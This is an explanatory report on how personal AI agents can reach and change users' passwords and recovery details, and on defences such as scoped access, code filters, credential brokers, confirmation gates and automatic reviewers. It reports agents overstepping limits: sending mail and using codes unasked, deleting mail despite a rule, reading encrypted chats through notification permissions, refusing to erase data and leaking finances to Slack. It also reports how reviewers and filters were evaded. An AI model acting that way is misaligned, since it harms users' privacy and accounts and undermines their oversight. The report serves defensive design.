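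No published case shows a consumer agent completing a password reset with read-only mail access. The closest evidence involves Jamei's login code and a sign-up code. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* relays a post by Anita Kirkovska, who was worried after Instinct took the sign-up code from her email to finish a booking on the restaurant site Resy.

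### Narrower scopes

The simplest way to limit an agent's access is to grant it fewer permissions. Users can choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it (Meta, 2026). According to Axios, they can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta states that Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user keeps them in the same Accounts Centre as Muse, so a user who wants few connections should check these first.

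Limiting how long an agent can access a mailbox does more to prevent password resets than limiting whether it can read or send mail. A reset link often expires within an hour, so the agent needs mailbox access before then to use it. If Joan lets her agent read her mail for ten minutes to find a receipt, it could reset a password in that time, but it couldn't do so a month later when a shop login fails overnight.

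OpenClaw shows what can happen without scopes. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes how it kept the user's access keys in one unencrypted file that every add-on could read. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers published add-ons that copied this file. Researchers first found 341 malicious add-ons, and by February 2026 they had found more than 800, about 20% of the public collection. If each add-on had received its own short-lived, scoped token, a calendar add-on could not have opened the user's mail, and a stolen token would soon have expired. Auth0 sells a service that issues such tokens. By default, its tool also blocks requests that would send a token outside the service it belongs to, so a Gmail token can go only to Google's API addresses.

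These controls protect well against thieves, but they would not stop Joan's own agent from resetting her shop password, because the agent would be using the mail token as intended.

A scope could solve this if it left out security messages. Auth0 describes rules that let an agent read one folder of files but not another, and a mail provider could similarly block access to a folder of codes and reset links. It could also limit the agent to the sender, date and subject of every message. Joan's agent could then tell her that a bill had arrived but couldn't open a link in it. However, the agent could no longer summarise her mail, and it could still read codes that some services put in the subject line.

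Scopes also become less suitable over time. Meller (2026), in *It’s incredible. It’s terrifying. It’s OpenClaw*, objects that consent screens depend on the agent continuing to behave as the user expected when she agreed, although its tasks change every week. He writes for 1Password, which sells an alternative, but the objection fits Joan's case. She allowed her agent to read mail so that it could summarise messages, and the same permission lets it read a password-reset email when a login fails.

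### Hiding codes and reset links

Meta instead lets Muse read mail but says it makes Muse ignore one-time codes and reset links. This could mean that Meta has told the model not to use them, or that software removes them before the model sees the message. Removal is much safer, because an instruction can be lost when the model's context is compacted, and text from a stranger can lead the model to disregard it.

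Two reports suggest that Meta removes login codes from what its Muse agent can read. Kumari wrote that Meta built a separate vault for reset links and two-factor codes while employees were testing Hatch. Hatch seems to be Muse's earlier name, since an illustration in Sheasha (2026), *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, still has "hatch" in its file address. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* mentions filters that redact one-time passcodes from email.

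eWEEK also reports that the filter had a hole. Meta pays outside researchers who find security flaws, and on 2 November 2026 it disclosed that one of them had got passcodes past the filter with specially formatted text. The award was $90,000, in a programme that has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings. Meta says it has corrected the weakness. eWEEK does not describe the formatting or mention whether reset links could get through as well.

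A filter that hides reset links from an agent has to recognise messages from thousands of websites, each with its own wording and layout. A site usually sends the same reset message every time, so a filter that misses one link from a site will usually miss them all. If the filter recognises the messages of 99 sites in 100, someone with 200 accounts would have about two whose reset links the agent could always read, and wouldn't know which ones.

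The filter also blocks codes that the user would like the agent to use. Kirkovska's restaurant booking would have stopped until she typed in the code herself. That seems acceptable, since it takes a few seconds, but people who want an agent to work while they sleep will dislike it. Meta's statement covers only email, not text messages, notifications or anything else on a screen.

### A separate mailbox

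An agent can also have its own email address, as Instinct's agents do. If Joan uses that address for the agent's bookings and doesn't connect her own mailbox, the agent never receives the reset messages for her existing accounts. Meller describes a 1Password customer who was alarmed by how much OpenClaw could reach on an everyday laptop, and who moved it to a separate computer with its own mailbox and password vault.

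Keeping an agent out of its user's mailbox is a stronger limit than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising reset messages. But many people want an agent to deal with their own mail. A user could forward only some messages to the agent, such as everything from a shop. However, the shop may send reset links from the same address as its receipts, and a rule that selects by sender would forward both. It is safer to forward individual messages by hand, or to write a rule that also requires a word such as "receipt" in the subject line.

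When an agent opens an account with its own email address, it has full control of that account and can reset the password. This hardly matters for a restaurant booking, but a phone contract is better registered with the user's own address. The company that runs the agent also runs its mailbox, so a user who stops using the agent could lose the mailbox too, and with it the ability to reset the phone account's password.

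### What a credential broker does during a login

Limiting an agent's access to email doesn't protect an account whose password the agent already has. A credential broker keeps the password away from the AI model. 1Password has published the most detailed description of one, for its version that works with Anthropic's Claude, in which a login takes six steps.

1. *Pairing.* The user links the Claude app to 1Password once. 1Password checks the app's digital signature and rejects requests from other programs.

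2. *Session keys.* When Claude begins a new session, 1Password issues keys for that session alone. A login that the user approves for one session is invisible to the others.

3. *The request.* At a login page, Claude describes what it wants to do and may give a reason. 1Password uses this description to find matching logins but does not trust it.

4. *The approval.* The user sees a prompt in the 1Password app. She can approve the suggested login, choose a different one or refuse.

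5. *The login.* Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and submits the form. 1Password does this only on a website that matches the saved address. If the login fails, it clears the fields before Claude looks again.

6. *The end of access.* 1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when Claude reports that the task is complete or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest.

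The tool can also fill in one-time codes, so a single approval may cover both the password and the second factor. According to the 1Password user guide, this version requires a Mac and does not support passkeys.

In October 2026 the company extended the idea to other products as 1Password for Agents. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* lists products including Muse, OpenAI's Dots and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, while TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* reports that Muse and Grok Bot came first and that Dots was still "coming soon". UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access* describes a similar sequence, in which a digital key identifies the agent, the user receives a notification and approves the request, and the login follows. Access lasts for one session, but none of these reports gives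 a limit in hours, so the nine-hour cap may apply only to Claude.

A broker prevents several of the failures that researchers have found. In one of Okta's tests, an agent typed all its stored credentials into a web form, which a broker would have prevented because the model never receives them. A fake shop page gets no password from the broker because its address doesn't match the real shop's. The approval step is also safer than the setup Zenity Labs exploited, in which an unlocked 1Password extension filled in passwords for Comet without approval.

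If the broker uses Joan's own password store, and her phone does too, the phone and the agent are also less likely to have different passwords. Her coffee order went wrong because the agent had an outdated copy of the password.

### What the agent can do once it is logged in

The broker's protection ends once the agent has logged in. 1Password writes that its guarantees do not cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists" and leaves that to the company that makes the agent. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* describes the same limit in the newer version, where the agent never learns the password but is signed in and can act.

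Suppose Joan approves a login to the shop. The agent can then change the contact address on the settings page, just as she could, or set a new password, which it would then have. If the shop requires the current password first, the agent needs the broker's help again, and Joan might see a second prompt that looks much like the first. 1Password's document covers logins but not this case.

A password change during such a session could also lock Joan out. While Claude controls a browser tab, 1Password removes its own buttons and messages from the page, including the prompt to save a new password, which keeps the agent from clicking on them. But if the agent changes the shop password, Joan may not be asked to save the new one, leaving the old one in 1Password. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has reported it happening. A broker could avoid the problem by handling password changes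 itself.

A broker also doesn't prevent password resets after a failed login. After 1Password clears the fields and reports the failure, the agent is back on a page with a "forgot password" link, and if it can read Joan's mail, it can reset the password.

The time limit does not necessarily end the agent's access, because the shop's session cookie may remain in the browser for weeks after 1Password discards its copy of the login. A user who wants access to end with the task should have the agent log out, or close the session from the shop's security page.

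### How many of Joan's accounts stay exposed

Joan's agent can read her mail, see her text messages on the laptop screen, log in to the shop with a stored password and use an open session at the carrier. The table shows how many accounts the agent could change a credential on under each limit, assuming that the limit works perfectly, that being logged in is enough to change a credential, and that the carrier refuses to move Joan's number to another SIM card.

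| Limit | Exposed accounts | How the agent could still change them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Mailed links, texted codes and two logins |
| Mail token that shows only sender, date and subject | 5 | Texted codes open the mailbox, which gives it the links |
| Filter for codes and links in connected mail | 5 | The same |
| Separate mailbox for the agent, with Joan's disconnected | 5 | The same |
| Broker, with no login approved and no session open | 5 | Mailed links and texted codes |
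| No access to the screen or text messages | 3 | Mailed links reset the carrier, shop and social accounts |
| No screen or texts, plus any one of the three mail limits | 2 | It is still logged in to the carrier and can log in to the shop |
| All limits together, while Joan has approved a shop login | 1 | It is logged in to the shop |
| All limits together, with no login approved | 0 | None |

Restricting the mailbox connector alone doesn't change the count, because the agent can still use texted codes to open Joan's mail in its browser, where neither the token's scope nor a filter on the connector applies. Turning off screen access is the only measure that lowers the count by itself.

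If the carrier agrees to move Joan's number to a SIM card that the agent can use, five accounts are exposed again, whether the earlier limits had reduced the number to three or to two. Joan should therefore end the carrier session as soon as she has her bill.

The count shows what an agent could do at worst, for example on an attacker's instructions, not what it is likely to do. An agent told only to order coffee has little reason to break into Joan's mailbox by text message first, so hiding the shop's reset link would probably make it stop and ask her. The mail limits therefore protect against ordinary mistakes better than the table suggests.

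The agent in the last two rows can also do much less for Joan. It can't sort her inbox or read her screen, and it needs her approval for every login. She may reasonably accept less protection. She could let the agent read filtered mail but not her text messages, which would leave only her shop and carrier accounts open to a reset, and then log out of the carrier account. Her mailbox and bank account would be safe from a reset as long as the filter worked.

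### When an agent goes around a connector

All these limits assume that the agent reaches a service only through the connection the user set up for it. Reuters tested this assumption in a November 2026 investigation, which The Straits Times also published as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. The investigation followed the case of the Meta employee whom Muse reminded about a Signal message. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

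Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

| Device | What Muse did |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Read the messages through its access to notifications |
| Apple laptop | Read them with the accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | Could not read them, because the phone blocked the request |

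On the first two devices, Muse used permissions granted during its initial setup instead of a connector. Apple provides accessibility tools so that people with disabilities can operate a computer, and a program with permission to use them can read what other programs display.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The tests are consistent with his claim about permissions, because someone had granted them during setup. Meta and its critics disagree about what the user agreed to. Permission to see notifications may technically be enough for an agent to read an encrypted conversation, but few people would expect that when they grant it.

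The tests are small, and Reuters does not report how many attempts the testers made. The testers also asked Muse directly for the messages, so the results show that it can read them but not how often it does so unasked. Another reason for caution is that Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp. But the employee's complaint was about a reminder nobody had requested, and it matches what the testers found on Android. Together, the complaint and the tests are good evidence that an agent can read from a service the user has not connected to it.

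None of the tests involved a one-time code. A texted code normally appears in a notification too, so the permission that exposed Signal messages would probably also expose the code. It is unclear whether Muse would ignore a code in a notification, because Meta has promised this only for email. A mail filter and a strict connector therefore do little to protect Joan if the agent's app on her phone can read every notification.

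Apple closed the route on its laptops in the week of Reuters' report, with an update that sharply restricts how developers may use the accessibility tools and adds permissions meant for agents. The change came after a columnist for Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. Google said it was considering changes and, like Meta, noted that users must deliberately allow access to notifications. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to have a standard way to mark an app as off-limits to agents, which the operating system would enforce. Such a mark would also be useful for authenticator apps and apps that receive verification codes.

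Until then, users can check the notification, screen-recording and accessibility settings on each device. The iPhone result suggests that a block in the operating system is more reliable than the agent's own list of connected apps.

### What disconnecting a service undoes

An agent may still have copies of a user's mail after she disconnects her mailbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, Claire Vo said that Instinct could still summarise the copies it had kept even though the connector was off.

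According to Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, Instinct told Vo that it kept the messages in plain text for later searches. That explanation came from the agent itself and may not reflect how its makers store data. Another tester, Peter Yang, posted that the agent refused to erase what it had taken from his Gmail account. He added that its developers later provided a setting for this. Muse has a similar function that resets the agent and deletes all the data it holds for the user.

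Stored mail is a serious privacy problem, but it is less likely than a live connection to lead to a password reset. The links and codes in it have usually expired, and the agent can no longer see new ones. However, recovery codes and passwords work until someone replaces them, so if Joan ever mailed herself either, an old copy is as useful to the agent as a live connection.

Disconnecting the mailbox affects only one of the ways in which an agent can reach her accounts.

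| What the agent has | After Joan disconnects her mailbox | What else she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Token for reading mail | It stops working once the mail provider cancels it | Check the provider's own list of connected apps |
| Copies of old mail | They may remain | Delete them in the agent's settings |
| Recovery codes in those copies | They still work | Have the provider issue new ones |
| Open sessions in the agent's browser | They stay open | Log them out on each site's security page |
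| Passwords in the agent's store | They still work | Delete them and, if the model may have seen them, change them |
| Access to notifications or the screen | It continues | Turn it off on each phone or computer |
| A recovery address or passkey that the agent added | It stays on the account | Remove it in the account's security settings |
| Accounts under the agent's own email address | They still depend on that mailbox | Move them to Joan's address |

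Joan should move the accounts in the last row before she closes the agent's mailbox, because the sites may send a confirmation there. She should also look for unfamiliar recovery addresses before she deletes the agent's activity record, because that record may be her best clue to which accounts the agent changed.

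## Asking the user before credentials change

An agent logged in to Joan's shop can change her password there, even if it can access little else. If she wants to keep the agent logged in, something has to stop it before the change and ask her. That can be the model itself, following an instruction, or ordinary software that the model cannot override.

### An instruction and a gate

Joan can write "ask me before you change a password" in her agent's settings. This works only if the instruction is still in the context when a login fails, and the model recognises that it is about to change a password and follows the instruction. An agent can break a rule even when it is in the context. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail despite an instruction to confirm first, then told her that it remembered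 the rule and had broken it.

A confirmation gate is a check in ordinary software that stops an action until the user approves it, regardless of the model's output.

1. The model decides to submit the form with the new password and passes this action to the software that operates the browser.

2. The software compares the action with a fixed list before carrying it out. Password changes are on the list.

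3. The software holds the form back and sends a request to Joan's phone.

4. If she approves, the software submits the form. If she refuses or doesn't answer, it discards the form and tells the model that the change did not go ahead.

The gate keeps the form from reaching the shop even if the model fails to apply Joan's rule, misreads the page or follows instructions in a stranger's text. This works only if every route to the shop passes through the gate. An agent that can also run its own programs on the same computer could contact the shop without using the browser, so the gate would have to cover that route too.

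*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with an enforced gate in four coding agents. It could not settle at least three of its hypotheses because its author did not collect the relevant measurement. Chen's compaction experiments are better evidence that written instructions fail. The case for the gate rests mostly on its design. The gate applies the rule outside the model, so the rule still holds if the model forgets it.

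### What the gate has to recognise

A confirmation step can still miss a credential change if the software doesn't recognise it. An agent that controls a computer through its screen sends clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Save" looks the same whether it saves a password or a delivery note.

Passwords are the easier case because many sites mark the new-password field in the page's code for password managers, and a gate can check for the same mark. A credential broker offers a firmer check. If the browser accepts new passwords only from the broker, and the broker waits for Joan's approval, the model cannot set a password by typing its own.

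Recovery addresses are harder to spot, since a shop may call the field "contact email". The gate could hold back any form that replaces Joan's email address or phone number, because software can compare what the form sends with what the account had before. It would sometimes stop a harmless form and delay her by a few seconds. The gate can block the whole security page for accounts where the agent should never change a credential.

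Some credential changes don't involve a form. For example, an agent that can send mail could ask the shop's support staff to replace the recovery address. A check on forms alone would miss this, so the agent's outgoing mail needs a check too. These are design proposals and don't describe any particular product.

### Rules for Joan's agent

The rules below depend mainly on how easily Joan could undo a mistake and whether the account can be used to recover others.

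| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the shop with the saved password | Allowed | The login leaves every credential as it was |
| Generate a new password and save it beside the old one | Allowed | The shop still accepts the old password |
| Report a failed login or a security notice | Allowed | Joan needs to know, and nothing changes |
| Request a reset link or code for the shop or social account | After approval | The old password still works, but an agent with a code is likely to go on and use it |
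| Set a new password there, through a reset or on the settings page | After approval | Her other devices may lose access, but she can repair this through her mailbox |
| Change the recovery address or recovery phone number there | After approval, and only to an address or number that Joan has listed herself | She might not notice a mistake for months |
| Create an access token or extra password there for another program | After approval | It adds a way into the account that may outlast a password change |
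| Add, replace or remove a passkey or second factor on any account | Never | Joan usually needs her own device for this, so the agent saves her little, and a mistake can lock her out |
| Read or replace recovery codes | Never | Anyone who has them can skip the second factor |
| Make any credential change at the mailbox or phone carrier | Never | These two accounts can recover most of the others |
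| Make any credential change at the bank | Never | Her money is at stake, and she rarely needs to do it |
| Make any credential change on the account she uses to log in to the agent, or edit these rules | Never | The agent could otherwise remove its own limits |

The rule for new passwords also applies when a site requires a new password because the old one has expired. If Joan logs in to her agent with her social account, as a Muse user might with Facebook, the last row also applies to that account.

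An agent that is never allowed to change certain credentials can still help the user change them. If thieves have copied Joan's mailbox password, the agent can warn her, open the right page on her screen and explain the steps, while she types the new password. The ban may be too strict for someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to operate. Such a user could let the agent make these changes if both she and a relative approve.

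Joan may also find the middle rows tiresome and want the agent to reset her shop password whenever a login fails. She should be able to give this standing consent through a setting in the gate that applies only to the shop. If she gave it as an instruction to the model instead, the instruction could be lost in a summary, or the model could apply it to her other accounts.

### What a good request contains

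"Allow the agent to continue?" gives Joan nothing to judge. A useful request for the coffee order would contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The account | Your shop account, under your usual email address |
| The exact change | Replace the password through a reset link |
| The reason | The shop rejected the saved password at 9:14 |
| What will stop working | The old password, on your phone and every other device. The shop may also log those devices out |
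| How to reverse it | You can't restore the old password from here, but you can set another through your mailbox |
| Other choices | Enter the current password yourself, or leave the coffee for later |

The last row is the most useful because Joan changed the password on her phone last week, and her phone still has the new one. Once she sees that the agent's copy is out of date, she will probably enter the current password without needing a reset.

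The software that asks the user for approval should read the account and the requested change directly from the form. If the model writes this part of the request, a mistaken or hijacked model can describe a new recovery address as "updated delivery details", and the user will approve a change they didn't intend. The model can supply the reason for the change, since the form doesn't contain it, but the request should label it as the agent's own explanation.

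Each approval should cover one change with fixed details and expire after a few minutes. If the agent then enters a different address, the change needs a new approval. No response counts as a refusal. After a refusal, the approval gate should wait before accepting another request for the same account, because an agent or attacker could otherwise keep sending requests until the user gives in.

She also has to answer somewhere the agent can't. Her agent reads her mail and her laptop screen, so it could open a link in an approval email or copy a texted code. If it can control the mouse, it could also click "Approve" on the laptop. A reply in the chat isn't safe because someone who has taken over her messaging account could send it. A prompt on her phone that needs her fingerprint or face avoids these problems, as long as the agent's own app can't give the approval.

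### Approving the order does not approve the reset

When Joan asked for coffee, she didn't know that the login would fail. Nobody had mentioned a password reset, so she couldn't weigh it against a later delivery. Her request is good evidence that she wants coffee and is willing to pay for it, but little evidence that she would give up a working password to get it this morning. If approving a task meant approving every step towards it, a user who made even a minor request would also be permitting the most serious changes.

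Asking is useful even if the user would nearly always say yes, as may be true of Joan at the shop. The agent can't tell from a failed login whether this is one of the exceptions, and Joan often can. Waiting for her answer usually causes little delay, because the agent can get on with other tasks in the meantime.

Anthropic takes a similar view of consent in the automatic reviewer it built for its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, a distinction the gym-booking agent failed to make. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate copies of a program's code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete them in bulk.

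### Muse's settings and the Sentinel

According to Axios, Muse's checking agent, the Sentinel, can allow a proposed action, block it or send it to the user. Meta says it keeps the two agents apart at the system level, so Muse cannot reach the internet simply by ignoring the Sentinel.

It is less clear how the Sentinel decides when to ask the user. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that an AI model makes at least some of the decisions. If the model mistook a password reset for a routine step, it would let the reset through without asking. Meta does have one fixed rule, as its UK announcement promises that purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long this permission lasts, though Meta says that "each yes covers only what you approved".

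That principle fits credential changes well, but Meta's two announcements give emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions and don't mention password or recovery address changes. If Joan lets Muse use the shop for a week without asking her, it is unclear whether that permission includes the shop's security page. The "hard gate" from the Hatch tests might cover changes there, but Kumari does not list every action it stops.

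Muse's default setting is "ask for some actions", Engadget found when trying the app. Users can switch to "always ask" in the permissions tab. Engadget's reporter suggests considering the switch because the default relies on Meta's AI to judge which actions are low-risk, and Meta warns that Muse may take unexpected actions. The stricter setting probably makes an unapproved password change less likely, but it produces many more requests. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

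Muse keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do and every permission the user has approved. After an unexplained password change, the user could check the record for a permission that covered it.

### Claude, Codex and Chrome

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could originally read files without approval but had to ask the user before changing anything. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes this arrangement, under which users could also grant lasting permission for routine tasks. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user.

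This now affects people who don't write software. On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps, starting the following week. The automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another way when an action is blocked. In Claude Code, the user must approve actions by hand again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

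Anthropic's rules for the reviewer include a case close to Joan's. An agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens instead of asking, which the reviewer would now block. But the rules also make an exception for "standard credential flows". A password reset is a standard procedure, but in Joan's case it would also be a way around a failed login, so a reviewer could either allow or block it. Anthropic wrote these rules for programming work and doesn't discuss resets on websites.

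Users can also let Claude send, answer and forward Gmail messages without their approval, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry that reports no actual incidents. A user who turns this on to save time on routine replies also loses the chance to stop a message asking a shop to change her recovery address.

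OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In Google's Chrome, the user approves each automatic password change separately, rather than as part of a larger task. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) groups members' shared practices by layer, including the model, the software around it and the tools it uses. Under that grouping, "ask me first" is a safeguard in the model, and a confirmation gate belongs in the surrounding software or the tools.

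### An email and a bank balance

Two cases from 2026 show agents taking a step that their users would have wanted to see first. Neither involved a credential change.

Instinct sent an email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account without asking her, and although the email was innocuous, it broke her trust in the agent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). It is unclear whether Instinct had an approval step that failed or had none for this kind of message. Spear Street Technology says it made changes afterwards, but it is also unclear whether these were new instructions to the model or a check enforced by software. These details would matter more for a password reset than for this email, because Stanton could see the sent message, while Joan might not discover a reset until her phone prompted her to log in.

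Shane Mac, head of the software company XMTP Labs, used several copies of Grok Bot as assistants. One had access to his bank account and was supposed to send him a private monthly summary, and another had access to his company's Slack. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relays a report by the German magazine t3n, describes how his financial report appeared under his name in a channel for executives. Colleagues could see his balance, income and spending for about two hours.

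The finance bot had no access to Slack, but the two bots could communicate. One of them had the title "CFO", and the other apparently concluded that its report belonged in the executives' channel. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. Mac wrote that nobody had prompted the post, and he switched off all his personal connectors for the time being. These details come from his own account.

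Each bot had limited permissions, but together they had enough to publish Mac's finances. Agents could combine their permissions to reset a password too. If one of Joan's agents reads her mail and another does her shopping, the first could pass a reset code to the second. Requiring approval based on either agent's list of connectors would not catch this. The system has to ask the user before the final step, whichever agent takes it. That step was the Slack post in Mac's case and would be the password change in Joan's.

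### How closely people read requests

An approval request protects Joan only if she reads it. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most of those requests were for harmless commands that users were right to approve, so the figures don't prove carelessness.

To test whether people refuse permission requests they should not approve, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

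Anthropic published the study to justify asking users less often, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people guarding their own files might look more closely. But the testers knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful. The drop within a session is harder to explain by the artificial setting, because that setting was the same for early and late requests.

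Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than caution, but they suggest that people read a request when it is less frequent and describes something they care about. A request to change a password can be both infrequent and important to the user.

Many users also switch the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Requests to approve credential changes should not include a "don't ask again" button. The option to approve future changes should be in the settings, where Joan can choose an account and an end date when she isn't in a hurry.

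### How well automatic reviewers do

In the same study, Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall over a session. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so 110 got past both the reviewer and the testers.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first check either allows or blocks the action, and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the decision, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

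On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. But the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases were probably harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the testers' study.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said earlier for consent to the action. For example, a reviewer could treat "Reorder the coffee" as approval for every step towards the order. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A fixed rule that every password change needs its own approval means the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the user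 has already consented.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, in particular because the reviewer doesn't check some file edits. A reviewer can only stop actions that the software submits for review. Likewise, a gate that doesn't cover a contact-address form can't stop an agent from using it to change the address.

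Automatic review looks stronger against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without the extra checks, so most of the resistance came from the models. Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

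The reviewer is most useful to Joan for the hundreds of small actions she would never read. It is a poor substitute for asking her about a credential change, because it can't check whether the right password is on her phone.

### Forty requests a day or one a month

Suppose Joan's agent could ask her about every action, forty times a day, or only about credential changes, about once a month. All the rates and times below are assumptions. The 5% rate matches the testers' result after 50 requests, but nobody has measured how closely people read one request a month.

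| | Every action | Credential changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a 30-day month | 1,200 | 1 |
| Time Joan spends on each | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total time in a month | 100 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of unwanted credential changes that reach her as a request | 100% | 90% |
| Share of these that she refuses | 5% | 80% |
| Unwanted changes stopped, out of 100 | 5 | 72 |

The second arrangement stops far more unwanted changes, although the gate fails to recognise one in ten. If *g* is the share of unwanted changes that the gate recognises and *r* is the share of those that Joan refuses, the arrangement stops *g* × *r* of all unwanted changes. It beats asking about everything when *g* × *r* is above 5%. With *g* at 90%, Joan needs to refuse only about 6% of the unwanted changes that the gate recognises to reach that threshold. If she refused one in five, the arrangement would stop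 18 in 100.

The comparison leaves out emails, purchases and everything else the forty daily requests cover. Joan still needs some protection for these, such as Muse's rule for purchases and an automatic reviewer for the rest. She could also add more kinds of action to the gate's list, but each one would bring more requests, and she would then be likely to read the one about her password less carefully.

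## How account providers lock agents out, and the safer access they can offer

A confirmation gate protects Joan only if her agent's maker has built one, and her bank can't tell from a login whether the agent has a gate. Providers rely on their own defences, which work the same way whatever software the customer uses. Most were designed before personal agents existed, to stop thieves with stolen passwords. An agent that logs in with the user's password can look like such a thief, and if the provider blocks the account, the user is locked out too.

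### Why an agent's login looks like a thief's

When someone logs in, the provider receives a password, a network address, some browser details and the timing of each click. Fraud software typically combines these into a risk score. If the score is low, the login goes through. If it is higher, the provider asks for a second factor, and if it is very high, the provider may block the account until the customer proves their identity. Providers have good reason to keep the exact thresholds secret, because thieves would use them. An agent can raise the score in four ways.

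- Repeated failures. A thief who guesses passwords fails many times in a row. So does an agent that keeps trying an outdated password, and it may use up the permitted attempts overnight while the user is asleep.

- An unfamiliar location. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so its logins may come from a data centre far from the user. If Joan opens the bank's app at home ten minutes later, she appears to be in two places at once.

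- Automated behaviour. Criminals use programs to test stolen passwords on many sites, so fraud software looks for forms filled in within a fraction of a second or pages opened in the same order every time. An agent may do both.

- Unusual payments. A first payment to a new recipient from a new browser is a common sign of theft. Banks usually flag and block transactions by agents that have a customer's login, according to Gândul's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI în conturile clienților*, which relays reporting by Reuters.

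A sensible fraud rule can lock out mostly honest customers. Suppose that in one month, 1,000 customers' agents and 100 thieves log in to a bank from cloud computers, and the bank blocks every account accessed this way. The rule stops all the thieves, but 1,000 of the 1,100 blocked accounts, or 91%, belong to customers who sent the agent themselves. The bank may accept these lockouts, which each take a customer an afternoon to fix, to prevent thefts that could empty a savings account. It would do less harm by ending only the suspicious session and asking for confirmation on the customer's phone.

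Such a request for confirmation can also be confusing. An agent's login to Mahesh Vellanki's phone carrier account produced a security prompt that appeared to come from Iran. Nobody has established whether the connection really passed through Iran or why it seemed to. Providers usually estimate location by looking up the network address in a database, which can be wrong or out of date. The prompt alone is not evidence of an intruder or a lockout.

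The user still has to decide how to answer. If she rejects a prompt that her own agent caused, the provider may treat this as a report of an attack and block the account. If she gets used to approving the prompts her agent causes from strange places, she may approve one from a thief. The safest response is to reject any prompt she can't match to a task the agent is doing, even though this may interrupt the agent.

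### The Bank of America lockouts

TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords with AI* makes the most specific claim that agents have already caused lockouts. Its summary says customers are being locked out because of agents' mistaken purchases. The article itself only describes what can happen when a bank flags a payment. It credits the news site TechCrunch and gives no example of a customer who was locked out.

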